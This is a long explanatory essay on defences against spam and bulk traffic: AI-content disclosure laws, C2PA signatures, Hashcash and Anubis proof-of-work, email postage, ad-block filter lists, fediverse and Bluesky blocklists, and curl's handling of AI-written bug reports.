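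Penalties in California are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A second amendment to the Act, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)* analysis, written while the bill was still changing, lists removing the million-user threshold among the bill's aims, which would extend the marking duty to small companies.

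The European rules leave a gap at the stage where Leila's photograph lost its signature. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says that platforms that only host other people's content generally fall outside Article 50, although very large ones have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. California's platform rule is therefore more important for her. It covers social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with over two million monthly users.

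Most big AI companies have chosen to comply with the European law through a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commits them to marking images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because neither is good enough alone. They must also offer free detectors, with unlimited use for journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Google has signed, so it must let newsrooms use its detector more than its public site allows. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, around half of them small and recent companies (European Commission, 2026).

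The code makes some allowances for small companies. Those with fewer than a million monthly users can charge heavy users of an expensive detector, and anyone can rely on marks that a supplier adds. The second allowance only helps if the supplier is clear about what it marks. The owner of a small European game, for example, found no definite answer in Google's documentation and asked on its developer forum whether text from Google's model already carries a mark (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*).

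Neither law names C2PA, but both favour it. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), lets platforms ignore data that does not fit a widely adopted specification. The text does not settle whether a platform must show credentials from a small toolmaker that follows C2PA's format but is not on its trust list.

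### Could unsigned pictures become suspicious?

Gmail can penalise mail that lacks authentication, which gives senders a reason to add it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that signed metadata would need a similar incentive. Anyone can remove the metadata from a fake, and doing so is pointless only if viewers treat missing metadata as suspicious. Genuine pictures would then need metadata too, and the sites that carry them would have to preserve and read it. The paper argues that this is unlikely to work outside a stable and fairly centralised environment.

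A platform could not copy Gmail's rules today by refusing unsigned pictures, because it would lose most of its uploads. A company that sends bulk mail can add a few DNS records in an afternoon, but nobody can add a camera's signature to a photograph from 2015, and most devices in use don't sign anything. Platforms may instead adopt provenance data without enforcing it, as many domains did with DMARC.

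Suspicion of unsigned pictures could still grow without a rule. Suppose that people post 900 genuine pictures of a flood and 100 fakes, and that no fake has a valid camera signature. If 1 per cent of the genuine pictures have one, about 10 per cent of the unsigned pictures are fake. If 90 per cent have one, only 90 genuine pictures are unsigned, and 53 per cent of the unsigned pictures are fake. A sensible viewer would then trust an unsigned picture less, even though the number of fakes had not changed. Signing is likely to become more common, because Google's Pixel 10 phone already signs its pictures and California's rule for cameras starts in 2028.

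The burden would fall on people who have good reasons to lack a signature. A journalist may use an old phone, or may remove the data to protect a source's location. The maker of a free photo editor may be unable to get through the conformance programme, so a picture could lose its trusted status when someone adjusts its brightness in that editor. These people resemble the owners of small mail servers, who can do everything properly and still be treated as unknown senders.

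Defenders of the standard have good answers to some of these criticisms. Leila needs nobody's approval, because the certificate belongs to the camera. Signers need to be tested because a forger with a trusted certificate could pass off a fake as a camera original. According to C2PA (2025), its trust list is open to any certification authority that meets its published policy, and the organisation calls the conformance programme "transparent and unbiased". Most senders whom Gmail distrusts get much less explanation. Platforms do lose labels, but IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that they could implement C2PA tomorrow if they made it a priority.

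C2PA's defenders can also point out that the credentials are optional and that a missing record proves nothing. That is the right way to treat an unsigned picture in 2026, but C2PA does not decide how platforms rank pictures. The IETF had the same problem with its DMARC advice, which mail receivers could ignore. A rule against demoting pictures merely for lacking a signature would protect independent journalists better than cheaper certificates would, but neither Article 50 nor California's platform rule contains one.

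Leila can avoid the platforms by sending the original file straight to a newspaper, where the picture editor can check its signature. A journalist who publishes only on social media has to rely on the platform to keep the signature.

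## Making each message or visit cost something

Camera makers, telephone carriers and app developers all need somebody's approval before others will trust what they sign. An older idea needs no approval. It requires everyone to provide either a small payment or proof of work for each message or visit. Proof of work is a small computation that the sender's or visitor's computer must finish before the other side will respond. Ordinary people would hardly notice either requirement, but someone sending a million messages would.

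### Puzzles instead of stamps

This line of work began partly because a researcher came back from a short holiday to 241 emails. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor wanted a calculation that takes the sender some time, takes the receiver almost none to check, and takes no less time per message when done in bulk.

One of their suggestions uses square roots. In a toy version, a hash of the message gives the number 13, and the sender has to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 6, because 36 − 23 = 13. The receiver checks this with a single multiplication. With a divisor about 300 digits long, the fastest known method takes the sender about a thousand multiplications, while the receiver still needs only one. The hash covers the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer cannot reuse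 one answer for other recipients.

Requiring a puzzle for each message would also burden legitimate bulk senders, such as a conference sending an announcement to thousands of researchers. Dwork and Naor therefore let users keep a list of frequent correspondents, whose mail needs no puzzle. They also added a "pricing authority", a gatekeeper with a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles, which would stamp bulk mail to strangers for a fee.

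The cryptographer Adam Back removed the authority. Unaware of the earlier proposal, Back (1997), in *hash cash postage implementation*, announced a program called Hashcash that needs only a hash function. A hash looks random, so the only way to get one with a particular beginning is to keep trying different inputs. Back's example makes a stamp for a service called flame:

| Text | Its hash begins |
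|---|---|
| `09948flame` | `fbbea210` |
| `09948flame356018443` | `fbbead76` |

The number 09948 is the date, counted in days from the start of 1970. The program tried 57,450 endings before it found one that made the hashes match closely enough. Their first five digits agree, which is 20 bits, since each digit stands for four bits. Back had asked for only 17, so the extra three were luck. The receiver computes two hashes to check the stamp, then keeps a record of it until it expires so that nobody can use it twice. In a later version, the hash only has to begin with a certain number of zeros.

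Back predicted that a 20-bit stamp on every message would put spammers "out of business overnight". He also liked the idea politically, because people with little money could take part on equal terms with millionaires. In another message that year, *hashcash spam prevention & firewalls*, he preferred technical remedies to laws, which he feared might lead to "Internet Drivers Licenses".

### Why no price was right for email

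A 20-bit puzzle takes about a million tries. Back's test program made 7,218 tries a second, so a stamp would have taken over two minutes, and a million stamps more than four years. But a computer that makes a million tries a second needs only about a second per stamp and can send about 86,400 messages a day. A spammer with a botnet of 10,000 such computers can send 864 million a day without paying for the electricity.

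Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop the botnet, and whether it would still spare honest senders. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which they exempted.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about a dollar a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to make a dollar a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers a tenth of a cent per message, and might do so again if puzzles made spam scarcer. At that price, a computer has to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2, so each puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to keep it from sending that many.

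If a spammer had a million hijacked computers, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, to cut spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per computer | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
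| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure in the first column allows for the fact that honest senders may have computers a quarter as fast as the spammer's. The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch on a computer, write their mail and expect to send it straight away.

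The numbers are old, but faster computers don't help, because a harder puzzle slows both sides equally. The scheme depends on how much more computing honest senders can spare per message than spammers can, and hijacked computers make that margin very small. John Levine wrote on CircleID that Dwork had agreed hijacked computers made the idea unusable for email.

Others tried to make proof of work practical by requiring it from only some senders. Back pointed to a scheme that required it only for the first contact between two people. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that this might change the calculations but would bring many complications, and that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed giving puzzles only to senders whose mail a filter already suspects.

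*The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Debin Liu, 2007) proposes giving hard puzzles to newcomers and recent offenders, and easy ones to senders with a good record. In a simulation where the filter was right 99 per cent of the time, a spam message took about 349 seconds of computing and an honest one about 52. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, that is enough to deter spammers, but an ordinary sender with 60 messages a day would still need 52 minutes of computing.

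These repairs need a filter or a record of past behaviour, so they bring back the judgement that Hashcash was meant to avoid. Liu's newcomers also start under suspicion, because more than 95 per cent of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious. But they would at least know how much computing they had to do to get their mail delivered. If a village choir's new server had to spend 400 seconds on each of 80 messages, it would need about nine hours, and the mail would then arrive. If Gmail distrusts the choir's server today, no amount of computing will get its mail into the inbox.

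Such a system would be hard to start, because a receiver that insisted on stamps before most senders used them would lose wanted mail. Liu concedes that the model assumes everyone adopts the scheme at once, which rarely happens. Microsoft's Penny Black project relied on a central server to issue and check tickets, which Liu notes could have let Microsoft see who was writing to whom.

A programming course on the website Nakamoto attributes Hashcash's failure to the large mailbox providers, whose data let them control spam without requiring computation from senders. That may be why few people went back to the idea. But Laurie and Clayton's objection had nothing to do with Gmail, which opened the year they made it and was still tiny.

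### Postage in real money

Spammers can use hijacked computers to solve puzzles but not to create money, so a cash stamp looks stronger than a puzzle. In January 2004 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, predicted that "in the long run, the monetary method will be dominant". Mara (2004) reported in *Major ISPs Ponder ‘Postage’ To Stem Spam* that Yahoo and Microsoft were seriously considering such a charge.

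Levine had already explained that e-postage would fail because receivers would have to ask a bank whether each stamp was genuine and unused. In *Stopping spam isn't as easy as you might hope* (2003), he put American email at about a hundred billion delivery attempts a day, a thousand times the number of credit card payments. In *How much money is there in e-postage?* (2005), he supposed that senders would put a one-cent stamp on ten billion messages a day and that the bank would keep a tenth of the money. The bank would then have about a hundredth of a cent for each check, including checks on spam with fake stamps.

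Charging cash also creates problems. If a virus sends a thousand messages from someone's computer, either the victim pays or somebody has to decide whether a virus really sent them. Criminals could trick people into writing to addresses that collect the postage. Free mailing lists could not afford stamps, so most proposals let recipients waive the charge. Senders would then not know in advance what a message would cost.

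The closest thing to a working system was Goodmail, a company that charged senders for certified delivery to AOL and Yahoo users. It also checked senders' identity and reputation. According to BetaNews' *AOL, Yahoo to Charge Filter Bypass Fees* (2006), they needed a year of verifiable business history, a headquarters in the United States or Canada, six months' use of a dedicated address and a low complaint rate. The EFF warned that the fees would hurt non-commercial lists, such as those of local bowling leagues, and later said AOL and Yahoo had promised it that they would keep their free whitelists.

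Yahoo left in February 2010 because it thought it could offer the same service itself, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*. Goodmail then tried to sell itself, but Goodmail's head told Netimperative that the buyer withdrew at the last minute. Goodmail closed in February 2011. Atkins (2011), in *Goodmail Shutting Down*, thought the underlying problem was that companies with good sending habits already reached the inbox without paying. The companies that most needed the service presumably had poor complaint rates, and Goodmail would not accept them.

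In July 2026 Levine, in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, called email postage one of those "superficially appealing bad ideas" that won't go away, and said little had changed since 2003 except that some of the numbers needed a few more zeros.

### Anubis

Proof of work has had more success on websites. In 2025 the developer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before a site answers. Iaso, in *Why does Anubis use Proof-of-Work?*, credits Hashcash with the idea. It works like this:

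1. Anubis runs on the site owner's own server and receives each request before the site does.
2. If the visitor has no valid pass, Anubis replies with a short page containing a challenge string and a script. The visitor sees a cartoon character while the script runs.
3. The script adds one number after another to the string until the hash begins with four zeros. Each digit of the hash can take 16 values, so this needs 16⁴, or 65,536, tries on average.
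4. Anubis checks the answer with one hash and gives the browser a pass, which lasts seven days by default.

Back (2002) noted in *Hashcash* that when the server sets the challenge, an attacker can't spend a year stockpiling answers and then use them all in one day. Email cannot work this way, because the sender's computer may never talk directly to the receiver's.

Anubis spread mainly among open-source software projects, whose sites hold huge numbers of pages that few people read. The administrator K. Ryabitsev-Prime installed it for the public archives of the Linux operating system after crawlers using millions of addresses fetched millions of commits (records of changes to the code). Ryabitsev-Prime said of installing it, "I can't express how much I hate this."

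Anubis worked at first mostly because many crawlers never attempted the puzzle. According to Archiveteam's *Anubis*, the most common AI scrapers could not run scripts, and others lacked the modern browser features the puzzle needs. A commenter in the forum thread *anubis works* wrote that the worst crawlers pretend to be browsers and keep changing address. A crawler that gives its real name or keeps one address mostly avoids the puzzle, but the site can limit how fast it reads.

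The effect did not last everywhere. In 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit host for open-source projects, reported that AI crawlers could now solve the challenges. moelf shared the report on the discussion site Hacker News.

### What the puzzle costs a crawler, and a phone

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated what Anubis costs a crawler. A small cloud computer that Google provides free made about two million tries a second, enough to solve 32 puzzles. Ormandy assumed that 11,508 sites used Anubis, one for each person who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. That computer could get a week's pass to all of them in six minutes. The bill would stay below a cent a month until several million sites adopted Anubis.

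Ormandy's calculation assumes that the crawler keeps its passes. A crawler that poses as a new visitor on every page has to solve a puzzle every time. Even so, the small computer could solve the puzzles for the 71,000 daily requests to the history society's archive, from the earlier example, in about 37 minutes. A billion pages would take it about a year, a negligible amount of computing for a company with data centres. Running a full browser for each visit probably takes more computing resources than solving the puzzle.

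Making the puzzle harder slows down people before it hinders bots. In August 2026 semiquaver, a Hacker News user, reported that the FFmpeg video project had raised the difficulty on its mailing list archive from four zeros to six, and that an iPhone 17 took about three minutes to get in. The table uses the speeds of that phone and Ormandy's free computer to estimate how long each would take at each level.

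| Zeros required | Average tries | Phone browser, 100,000 a second | Free cloud computer, 2.1 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 168 seconds | 8 seconds |

Five zeros make the same 20-bit puzzle that Back proposed in 1997. The iPhone 17 is a recent and expensive phone, so a cheaper or older one would take much longer. Semiquaver also wrote a program for the phone's own processor that ran about 2,000 times as fast as the browser, and a crawler's owner can write a similar program.

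In response, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (September 2026) that the next version of Anubis would offer a puzzle that uses a lot of memory as well as processing power. Memory speeds differ much less between machines than processor speeds do. Laurie and Clayton cited a 2003 design of this kind that cut the gap between the fastest and slowest computers to a factor of four. The new puzzle should remove most of the advantage of special hardware and perhaps ease the burden on old phones, but a large AI company also has plenty of ordinary computers.

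The new puzzle runs on WebAssembly, a fast way to run programs in a browser, which some people switch off for security. Iaso wrote in *I hate compilers* of not wanting to "de-facto lock people out of websites", so browsers without WebAssembly get a slower version that will eventually finish. In version 1.20, Techaro, Iaso's company, added a challenge that works without JavaScript. Site owners decide which challenges to use, so visitors without JavaScript still depend on each site's settings.

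The same release let administrators weight each request by criteria they choose and check which network and country it came from. Like the repairs to Hashcash, these features depend on judging who is asking. Anubis already causes trouble for some harmless visitors. Archiveteam, whose volunteers save copies of websites before they vanish, says that Anubis can block its crawlers.

### Who can afford the price

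Anubis avoided the problem that held back Hashcash, because one site can install it alone and most visitors' browsers will run the script without preparation. The history society would not need data about visitors to other sites, a list of approved bots or a contract with a security company. Its readers would not need a Google account or an approved phone. Cloudflare's pay per crawl, by contrast, depends on knowing who the crawler is.

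Adding a small cost to each visit is a reasonable defence against careless bulk traffic, such as a badly written crawler that fetches the same archive every day. It stops working once the crawler's owner decides the site is worth an afternoon spent adapting the crawler.

Requiring computing work for each message or visit does very little against an attacker who has money or stolen computers, or who needs to reach only a few people. In one study, researchers sent personalised phishing messages to 7,700 people. A single machine could have added a 20-bit stamp to every message in a little over two hours. If the puzzle were 256 times as hard, a gang with 10,000 hijacked computers could stamp the same messages in about five minutes, and everyone else would wait about that long to send one email.

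## Shared filters, lists and vouching

Proof of work treats every visitor alike. Gmail and Cloudflare decide whom to trust, and mostly don't disclose their reasons. Volunteers or non-profits run some shared defences that also decide whom to trust, and people can choose which of these to use.

### EasyList

EasyList is a text file that tells an ad-blocking program which parts of a web page to leave out. Rick Petnel created it in 2005, and volunteers maintain it with the help of reports from users. *Who Filters the Filters* (2018), a study that its authors later updated, counted 71,217 rules in February 2019. There were three kinds:

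- **Network rules** (47.3 per cent) stop the browser from fetching something. For example, `||ads.example^` blocks every request to ads.example.
- **Element rules** (44.1 per cent) hide part of a page after the browser has fetched it. For example, `news.example##.sponsored` hides anything that the code of news.example marks as "sponsored".
- **Exception rules** (8.6 per cent) cancel another rule. For example, `@@||ads.example/player.js$domain=news.example` lets news.example load a video player that would otherwise not work.

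Network rules do more for the user, because an advertisement that the browser never fetches uses no data and cannot track anyone.

Anyone can read the list, propose a change, or copy it and maintain a different version. Gamba and colleagues report that volunteers settled disputes about what to block by arguing in public. Gamba and colleagues also cite an estimate that Adblock Plus, one program that uses the list, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

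*AutoFR* (2022) describes research by Alrizah and colleagues, who found that EasyList missed some advertisements and blocked some legitimate content, mostly because of errors by the volunteers who write it. *Blocked or Broken?* (2022) reports that when a blocked script changed to get round the list, the volunteers often took more than a month to respond. Many regional lists get even less attention.

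The list also accumulated dead rules. *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019) reports that it grew from several hundred rules to more than 60,000 in nine years, and that 90.16 per cent of its resource-blocking rules were not useful. People complain when they see an advertisement, but they usually don't notice a rule that no longer matches anything.

These weaknesses are easier to fix than mistakes in a private spam filter. The owner of a wrongly blocked site can find the rule responsible and ask the volunteers to remove it, and a visitor can switch off the blocker for that site.

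### How Chrome limited ad blockers

Companies control much of the software that uses the volunteer-run list. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began letting through advertisements that met its standards for size, placement and labelling. It charged larger advertisers for this. German courts upheld the arrangement. Raymond Hill kept his rival program, uBlock Origin, out of the scheme. Adblock Plus users who disliked the policy could switch programs for free and keep the same list, so Eyeo had little power over them.

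Google's power over Chrome users is greater. In 2019 it announced Manifest V3, a new interface for browser extensions. The old interface let an extension inspect each request before the browser sent it and cancel any it chose. With Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome its rules in advance and Chrome applies them, with limits on their number and complexity.

Google said it replaced the old interface because it gave broad powers to malicious extensions as well as legitimate ones, and because a browser can apply fixed rules more efficiently than it can run an extension's code for every request. Both reasons are reasonable, and EasyList's dead rules strengthened the second. But Google is also the largest seller of the advertising that these programs block.

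Chrome has its own filter too, which removes the types of advertisement that the Coalition for Better Ads considers unacceptable. Google co-founded this industry group, and neither filter-list volunteers nor consumer organisations were formally represented in it. Gamba and colleagues say that uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks a far wider range of advertising.

Firefox kept the old interface, so uBlock Origin still works fully there. Brave, which is built on the same code as Chrome, applies the volunteers' lists directly. Extension developers disagree about how much Chrome's change reduced blocking in practice. Still, the same list now gives different results in different browsers, although nobody restricted the list itself. Gamba and colleagues set three conditions for people to keep challenging such choices. Chrome weakened one of them, independent infrastructure, and left the other two in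 place.

Chrome users can still install Firefox in a few minutes. That is much easier than giving up a Gmail address.

### Open-source mail filters

SpamAssassin and Rspamd are free spam filters that anyone with a mail server can install. Both run many small tests on each message and add up the points. SpamAssassin normally treats a message as spam when it reaches 5 points.

Suppose a message gets 2 points because its server is on a blocklist, 1.5 because a link leads somewhere other than the address it displays, and 2.5 because its wording resembles earlier spam. The total is 6, so the filter marks it as spam. If the operator subtracts 3 points for mail from a trusted domain, the same message from that domain scores 3 and gets through.

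Rspamd has several thresholds, so it can greylist a slightly suspicious message, mark a worse one as junk and refuse only the worst. With either program, the operator can see which tests a message failed, tell the sender, and change the points for each test, whereas Gmail offers most senders nothing comparable.

The accuracy of these filters is hard to compare with Gmail's because nobody outside Google can run Gmail's filter on a fixed collection of messages. Researchers can send the same mail to accounts at several providers, but the results depend partly on the sender's reputation at each.

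Gmail's main advantage is probably its data on senders, which an open filter cannot get by examining a message more closely. Small operators can make up for some of this with outside blocklists such as Spamhaus's, but they then depend on whoever runs the lists.

### Mastodon's shared blocklists

Mastodon is free software for running a social network. Like email, it is federated, so people on one server can follow and reply to people on another. Each server's administrators set rules for their own users but cannot remove posts from other servers. If another server sends too much spam or abuse, they can block the whole server, including its well-behaved users.

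Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Of these, 364 (20.1 per cent) published their blocks, and 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, mentioned by 118 servers, followed by harassment and bots.

Few volunteers have time to check thousands of other servers, so several people and groups publish lists that others can copy. Zhang and colleagues compared five:

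| List | Main test for including a server |
|---|---|
| Seirdy Tier-0 | It appears on at least 15 of 27 chosen blocklists |
| FediNuke | It is among the worst servers on Tier-0 |
| CARIAD | At least 51 per cent of a group of sources, including major Mastodon providers, block it |
| IFTAS Do Not Interact | The list's curators recommend cutting it off |
| Garden Fence | The server sunny.garden and other chosen servers block it |

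Counting votes makes it harder for one administrator with a grudge to get a server listed. But the votes are not fully independent if administrators copy blocks from one another, and outsiders cannot always check them. For example, the maintainer of Tier-0 does not name the 27 sources. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, acknowledged in a draft specification for its CARIAD list that following the largest providers' decisions creates "clear and obvious bias".

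Some of the moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried that heavy blocking would hurt new servers that were still learning to moderate. One feared that hostile users would organise complaints against minorities, as they do on other social networks.

Two moderators wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought it was poorly moderated, but this would have cut their users off from a huge number of people. A small server doesn't have this protection against being blocked.

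Blocklists are only one reason for this imbalance. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that large user bases and popular posts attract people to a few servers, and that a few hosting companies make it cheaper and easier to set up a new server. Are We Decentralized Yet, a website that tracks concentration, counts mastodon.social and mastodon.online as one because the same organisation runs both.

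Funding has been a more immediate problem for the shared lists. IFTAS ran FediCheck, which automatically applied IFTAS's lists to a server. IFTAS (2025) announced in March that it was closing FediCheck and several other services, including one that scanned for images of child sexual abuse. Fediverse Report attributed the closures to a lack of funding. According to We Distribute's *IFTAS is In a Funding Crisis*, IFTAS had projected a budget of $1.2 million for 2025 and had applied for grants that might cover $300,000 of it.

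In July 2026 IFTAS (2026) announced that it was replacing CARIAD's broken web service with plain downloadable files. Administrators can choose a list of servers blocked by 51, 66 or 80 per cent of the sources. An administrator who wants to avoid blocking legitimate servers would choose 80 per cent, though that list will probably miss more bad servers. The files cost little to publish, and others can keep copies if IFTAS closes.

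Fediseer, another tool that Zhang and colleagues studied, adds vouching. Administrators can guarantee, endorse or censure other servers, and the guarantees form a "chain of trust". A spammer can set up a hundred servers in a day but would have trouble finding people to guarantee them, as would an honest newcomer who knows nobody. Fediseer does not block anyone itself, so administrators can still accept servers that nobody has guaranteed.

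### Bluesky's labelers

Bluesky is a social network that lets different organisations provide different parts of the service. Anyone can run a labeler, an account that attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and users. People who subscribe to a labeler can choose whether each label hides a post, puts a warning over it or has no effect. Jay Graber, then the company's head, told Fortune (2024) that Bluesky was "taking pieces of the social experience and handing them to third parties".

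*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 307 active labelers by April 2025. Independent labelers had issued 34.5 million labels, and the company's own had issued 12.3 million. But the company's main labeler applies to every account by default, while users have to find and subscribe to the others, so labels from an independent labeler with no subscribers have no effect.

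The labels are public, so outsiders can test them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 posts that the company's labeler had marked and agreed with 83.7 per cent of its decisions. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the labeler had, which means it caught only about 22 per cent of them. The researchers judged the posts themselves, so someone with a different idea of harm would get different figures.

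The labeler took a median of 7.1 seconds to mark pornography but 8.4 days to mark a post as rude. By then, most people who would ever see the post had probably seen it.

Users cannot switch off every labeler. To comply with national laws, the company runs separate labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which apply to anyone who connects from those countries. They issued only 115 labels in 2025, but a government that wanted more would not need users to subscribe.

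### Blocklists on Bluesky

Bluesky users can also publish lists of accounts to block. Subscribers block every account on the list, including any its owner adds later. Sokoto and colleagues found that only 2.52 per cent of users subscribed to a list, but that these subscriptions created more than 16 billion blocks, compared with 119 million that people made one at a time.

Power over the lists is concentrated. The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, had 66.3 per cent of all subscribers. The most popular list had 379,036 subscribers, so one mistake by its owner could cut somebody off from all of them. Some users complained that lists included them by mistake. Of the accounts on blocklists, 31.7 per cent had never posted, although some of these may have been bots that only followed or liked others.

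A listing does less harm here than a block by a large mailbox provider. Blocks of all kinds cut less than 1 per cent of the links between users and their followers, because most people who blocked an account had not been following it. Blocked accounts tended to become more active afterwards.

David Post defended the early email blocklists as voluntary. His argument is much stronger for Bluesky's lists, which readers choose themselves, although few subscribers are likely to check every name a list's owner adds.

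Bluesky remains the centre of the network. In its *2025 Transparency Report*, the company describes itself as the largest host of accounts (Bluesky, 2026). It counted 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, of whom only about 309,000, less than 1 per cent, used their own web domain as their username.

Independent organisations run thousands of the servers that store accounts. A small server needs little storage, according to *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe*. A relay, which collects posts from all these servers, needs far more computing power, so fewer people can afford to run one.

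Vouching shows the same pattern. Bluesky lets selected organisations confirm that accounts are genuine. A newspaper, for example, can verify its journalists. By the end of 2025 these organisations had verified 777 accounts, while Bluesky itself had verified 3,567.

### curl and AI-written reports

Open-source projects depend on strangers to report faults and offer improvements. One such project is curl, a free program for transferring data that a small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains. It used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws. In 2025 the team received more and more reports, produced with AI, of flaws that did not exist. Someone could generate such a report in a minute, while an expert might need hours to show that it was wrong. Spam creates the same imbalance between the sender's effort and everyone else's.

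The team first tried to filter the people who sent reports. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg asked them to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its security reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that the move was a mistake. Reports returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payment.

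By April the flood of nonsense reports had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that about 15 to 16 per cent of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, the same share as before the flood. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and almost all involved AI.

Ending the payments probably put off people who wanted easy money. Better AI models seem to have mattered more, since people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

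Good reports are harder to deal with than bad ones in one respect, because the team cannot throw them away. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected the suggestion that the team ignore AI-written reports, because they were typically accurate, though too long. Ignoring 100 of them would leave about 15 real vulnerabilities unfixed, which criminals could find with the same AI tools.

In May, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024 and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. The project stopped taking reports for part of the summer. When it reopened on 3 August, the first report arrived within 30 minutes, Stenberg (2026) told his mailing list. About ten reports arrived each day for several days in October.

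The team then made two changes. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explained that people had to report less serious vulnerabilities in public from 26 October. Anyone can now help assess and fix them. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions had fallen below the threshold for private handling. However, attackers can read about these flaws before users have installed a fix.

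The other change limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The limit hardly affects a stranger with one good fix, but it stops someone with a team of AI agents from submitting fifty at once. People can evade it with extra accounts, as they did the bans.

Reports also come from large companies. The project signed up for a free service from Anthropic that scans open-source software for flaws, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the email included a way to reproduce each flaw and, in many cases, a suggested fix. This saves some work, but the team still has to check every claim.

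### What vouching would cost

A project could go further and accept submissions only from people a trusted contributor vouches for. Suppose it gets 300 security reports a month, of which 45 are correct. People who have been vouched for send 30 of the 300, including 20 of the correct ones. If the project reads only those 30, it does a tenth of the work but misses 25 correct reports.

Vouching suits code better than security reports, because turning away a stranger's new feature is safer than leaving a security hole open.

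Vouching can still leave a project with fewer regular contributors in the long term, because a programmer who has no friends in the project may give up before anyone sees their work. A limit such as curl's allows newcomers to submit work. Projects that cannot cope even with two submissions from each stranger may need vouching, but it would be better to let newcomers earn it through small tasks than through personal connections.

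### Let's Encrypt

Web certificates show how a shared service can admit strangers without judging them. A site needs a certificate to encrypt its visitors' connections. Owners used to have to pay for one in most cases and install it by hand, so many small sites went without. Let's Encrypt, which the non-profit Internet Security Research Group runs, began offering free certificates to the public in 2015. It works like this:

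1. A program on the site's server asks for a certificate for its domain.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code.
3. The program puts the code in a file at an agreed address on the site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file, checking from several places on the internet.
5. If the code is correct, Let's Encrypt issues a certificate that lasts about three months. The program repeats the process before it expires.

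Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A village choir with a new site and no reputation can get a certificate in a minute, and it is as good as one for a large shop. A scammer can get one too, so encryption does not show that a site is honest. Let's Encrypt at first also refused domains that Google had flagged as dangerous, but it later dropped this check and left browsers and other services to warn people about such sites.

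Let's Encrypt now serves hundreds of millions of sites. Nottingham points out that the web's system of trust needs certificate authorities, which brings a risk of centralization. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a software bug that affected about three million certificates. Industry rules required it to revoke them within days, but it left more than a million in place at the deadline to avoid breaking the sites that still used them.

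The browser makers' published rules limit Let's Encrypt's power, and so do the public logs of the certificates it issues and the open standard for requesting them, which other authorities also support. If Let's Encrypt refused the choir, the choir's administrator could change a setting and get a certificate elsewhere the same day without visitors noticing.

Funding is a bigger risk, because Let's Encrypt depends on sponsors and donations, and IFTAS had to close services when its funding ran out. If Let's Encrypt closed, site owners would have to move to another certificate issuer, and Google runs one of the main free alternatives.
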